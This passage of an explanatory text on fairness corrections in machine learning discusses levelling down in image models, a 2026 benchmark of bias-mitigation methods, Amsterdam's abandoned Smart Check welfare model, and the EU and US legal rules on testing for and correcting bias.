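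In *Leveling Down in Computer Vision*, Zietlow, Lohaus and colleagues (2022) compared seven kinds of fairness method with an ordinary model for recognising attributes in the CelebA photos. Most of the methods improved the standard measures of fairness, but all seven reduced accuracy for both men and women. Philosophers call achieving equality by making the better-off worse off "levelling down", but here the worse-served group lost accuracy too.

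Zietlow and colleagues explain this with the decomposition into noise, statistical bias and variance. In a simple model, most of the gap comes from noise and statistical bias, which already cause errors in the training data, so a penalty measured there can act on them. A large image model makes almost no errors on its training photos. The penalty then has nothing to correct, and the gap on new photos is roughly

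error gap ≈ |V₀ − V₁|

which is the difference in variance. (This treats noise as zero because most image datasets record only one label per photo, although people often disagree about the right one.) A method that makes the model less accurate can still narrow the gap, since a model that guesses at random has the same error rates for everyone.

If variance is the problem, more varied training data should help. Zietlow and colleagues therefore used an image generator to blend each photo with similar photos that had the same label. One version of the method repeatedly identified the group with the lowest accuracy on held-out photos and created new images for it. The table shows averages over 32 attributes.

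| Groups and training set | Method | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy | Gap in true positive rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women, 10,000 photos | Ordinary | 89.4% | 85.7% | 23.2 points |
| | New images | 89.6% | 85.9% | 25.0 points |
| Sex and attribute (four groups), 160,000 photos | Ordinary | 87.4% | 61.7% | 22.0 points |
| | New images | 85.8% | 68.1% | 12.3 points |

In the first comparison, accuracy and the gap both rose slightly, so a developer who looked only at the gap would have rejected the better model. In the second, the worst-served group gained over six points, but overall accuracy fell. In the main tests, the method raised accuracy but lowered true positive rates.

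A simpler technique, RandAugment, randomly distorts training photos, for example by rotating them or changing their colours. In one test, it raised the worst group's accuracy from 89.2% to 90.2%, while the generated images alone raised it to 89.6%. Zietlow and colleagues recommend judging models by the error rate of the worst-served group and, where possible, collecting more real data from that group.

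### A benchmark of corrections without harm

RandAugment also did well in a larger comparison. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (Tan, Hu and Zhang, February 2026) tested 13 methods on seven image datasets: four of people, two of skin conditions, and Waterbirds. A correction counts as harmless only if no group does worse than it would with an ordinary model.

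The researchers argue that earlier studies often made new methods look better by comparing them with poorly tuned ordinary models. They therefore searched for the best settings for every method on every dataset, which took over 10,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. For the ordinary model, they chose the version that came closest to the best result seen for each group.

The table shows on how many of the seven datasets a method changed the results on new images. For skin conditions, the researchers measured how reliably the model ranked malignant cases above benign ones, and for the other datasets they measured accuracy.

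| Method | Worst group better | Gap narrower | Both groups worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| RandAugment | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| Making the groups' representations similar (FSCL) | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Resampling | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Separate classifier for each group | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Group DRO | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Penalty on the gap (GapReg) | 2 | 5 | 5 |

Group DRO and the gap penalty each narrowed the gap on most datasets, but in three of five such cases they did so by levelling down, which left both groups worse off. On one set of skin images, the gap penalty reduced the gap between age groups from 4.1 points to 3.1, but the worse-served group's score fell from 84.7 to 82.6.

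RandAugment, by contrast, improved the worst group's results on six datasets and left them unchanged on the seventh, but the better-served group often gained more, so the accuracy gap widened on five. Tan, Hu and Zhang's claim that it consistently improves parity is therefore true of the worst group's results but not of the gap. RandAugment's gains were modest, from 0.1 points on CelebA to 1.8 on a set of skin images. However, developers can use it without knowing anyone's group.

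Training a separate classifier for each group lowered the worst group's accuracy on Waterbirds from 84% to 64%. The groups are the image backgrounds, and the classifier for land backgrounds has only 56 waterbirds to learn from. A shared model can also learn what waterbirds look like from the images with water backgrounds.

Many differences between methods were too small to be statistically significant, and results on one set of images did not always hold on another. A method that retrains only a network's last layer seemed to help both groups on all seven datasets when the researchers were choosing its settings, but it helped both on only two when tested on new images. Most methods did better on Waterbirds, an artificial dataset, than on the photos of people. Tan, Hu and Zhang conclude that such datasets may make unfairness look easier to correct than it is.

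Larger networks brought no reliable gain. The choice of pretrained weights and optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) affected the groups' results more than the number of layers did. The researchers also tested language models that answer questions about images. The average gap for the Qwen2.5-VL models was 2.9 points with 7 billion weights, 7.7 with 32 billion and 3.4 with 72 billion. From the smallest to the largest model, the gap shrank in the Gemma 3 family (10.5 to 3.2) but grew in the LLaVA family (3.9 to 7.3). Larger models usually had higher average accuracy, but the choice of family affected the gap more than size did. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

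### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Laboratory tests leave out much of what happens when an institution uses a correction on real people. Amsterdam's case is unusually well documented because the city gave journalists its code, several versions of its model and summary results.

In 2019 Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a system to select welfare applications for investigation. An investigation can delay payments, and officials may ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. More than half of investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more errors and save €2.4 million a year, according to *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Trouw and Lighthouse Reports, republished by the Pulitzer Center.

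The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations. It chose a type of model whose workings staff could inspect, with 15 features such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxies such as postcodes. But the training data had faults that no choice of features could remove. According to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, over half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. The city also admitted that the label was open to subjective interpretation.

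Officials presented the plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body that included welfare recipients. The council's criticism led the city to drop some features, including age. In March 2022 the council still called for an end to the project, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

In the first test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and experts checked the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the false positive share, the number of people wrongly flagged in a group divided by everyone in that group. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Caseworkers, by contrast, more often wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals.

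Lighthouse Reports compared several measures for the original model:

| | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The last row would suggest a bias against Dutch applicants. As with COMPAS, the measures conflict because the groups had different base rates. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants in this data and 60% of the others had the label "investigation worthy".

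**The reweighting.** The city then changed the weights of the training cases. Among applications worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less to people with non-Western ones. Among the rest, it did the reverse. One standard formula for this is

weight = share of cases from the group × share with the label / share with both

Reweighting the training data suits a label that is prejudiced against one group. Suppose there are 50 non-Western and 50 Western applicants, and 30 of the non-Western and 20 of the Western applicants have the label "investigation worthy". Those 30 each receive a weight of 0.83, and those 20 each receive 1.25. The other 20 non-Western applicants each receive 1.25 and the other 30 Western applicants 0.83, so the two groups have the same weighted base rate. If the original difference in base rates is real, however, the weights remove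 it from the data the model learns from.

On the test data, the correction gave Western and non-Western applicants almost the same false positive share. But the two groups then differed more in the share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged, and the model became less fair to parents, whom the city had not considered in its bias analysis.

The city tried the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 real applications in the spring and summer of 2023. The bias had reversed, with women 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged and Dutch applicants more likely than others. The model also flagged more people than the city had intended and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications with problems. Lighthouse Reports thinks the cut-off was too low, which the city could have fixed, but found the reversal harder to explain.

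The reversal may be partly due to chance. If half the applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 120 women and 98 men, the difference would be 22%. A difference at least this large would occur about one time in nine even if the model treated both sexes alike. On its research website, openresearch.amsterdam, the city calls the bias analysis inconclusive and reports that the model appeared to perform better than the old method, with fewer false positives. The journalists disagree about the performance, but neither account shows that the correction worked.

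In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official responsible for social affairs, ended the project because the city could not be certain that the model did not discriminate. The project's manager had wanted another 12 months of testing. The city council agreed in April 2024 to stop. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for consultants. The model's entry in the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, titled *Researchworthiness*, now gives its status as "out of use". The entry still includes the claim, made before the pilot, that the model treats most groups more equally than caseworkers do.

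The city went back to its caseworkers, whose decisions its own analysis had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who had advised the city, thought it had chosen the wrong problem and asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. A false positive from that algorithm would mean an unnecessary offer of help.

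### European law

Under the EU AI Act, systems that score borrowers, filter job applicants or assess eligibility for public benefits are generally "high-risk". Article 10 requires their developers to use data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. The data must also suit the place and setting where people will use the system. Developers must look for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination and take steps to prevent and correct them.

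In the lending example, the sample already matched the population, so representative data would not have been enough. The duty to look for bias is more useful there.

These rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the EU amended the Act to delay them. The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) reports that the amendments have been in force since 27 July 2026. According to Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into other products.

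To look for bias, developers often need information that privacy law protects, such as ethnicity, religion, health or sexual orientation. Article 4a of the EU AI Act, added by the amendments, allows them to use this information if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough and using it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must protect the information, restrict access to it, record why they needed it and not share it with other parties. They must delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

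The original Act gave this permission only to developers of high-risk systems. The new article extends it to organisations that use such systems, and to developers and users of other AI systems where bias could cause serious harm or illegal discrimination. It does not require these groups to test for bias. The European Union's amending *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the example of tools that assess applications for public permits. It also says the permission is meant to apply already, so that developers can start testing before their main duties begin.

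The deletion rule may make it harder to notice when a correction fails. Amsterdam's correction seemed to work until the pilot, and a developer who had already deleted the sensitive data would have had to collect it again to notice the reversal. The ban on sharing may also hinder outside audits. Lighthouse Reports avoided a similar obstacle by sending its tests to the city, which ran them and returned only totals. Sex, age and nationality are not specially protected data, so ordinary privacy rules apply to them.

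### American law

In the United States, a hiring practice can be illegal because of its effects even if nobody meant to discriminate. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits this kind of discrimination, called disparate impact, in employment. If workers show that a practice excludes a disproportionate share of one sex or ethnic group, the employer must show that the practice is job-related and necessary for the business. The workers can still win if the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve the same purpose with less disparity. An employer whose model makes avoidable errors about a group is therefore in a weaker position than one with no better option.

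The federal government has retreated from enforcing the disparate-impact principle. An executive order of April 2025 made disparate-impact cases a low priority for agencies. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed removing the principle from its lending rules, and the next month the Justice Department repealed its disparate-impact rules for organisations it funds. But an executive order cannot repeal Title VII, so workers can still sue their employers, and some states have similar laws.

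American law also limits which corrections an institution may use. Since 1991 Title VII has banned employers from adjusting scores on employment tests or using different cut-offs by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Employers therefore cannot calibrate scores separately for these groups, even if the original scores underrate one of them. Lenders may not use race or sex to score applicants either, so they cannot add group-specific terms for those attributes. In 2023 the Supreme Court largely ended the use of race in college admissions. If group D in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's example were a racial group, the college could not admit that group's strong writers first.

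Legal restrictions on using group membership vary by field, as Wisconsin's separate risk tools for men and women show. New features, better labels and RandAugment are generally easier to defend, because developers need group membership only to test the result, and the finished model applies the same rule to everyone. Reweighting and group DRO also produce a single rule, but they use group membership to choose it, and it is less clear how a court would treat that.
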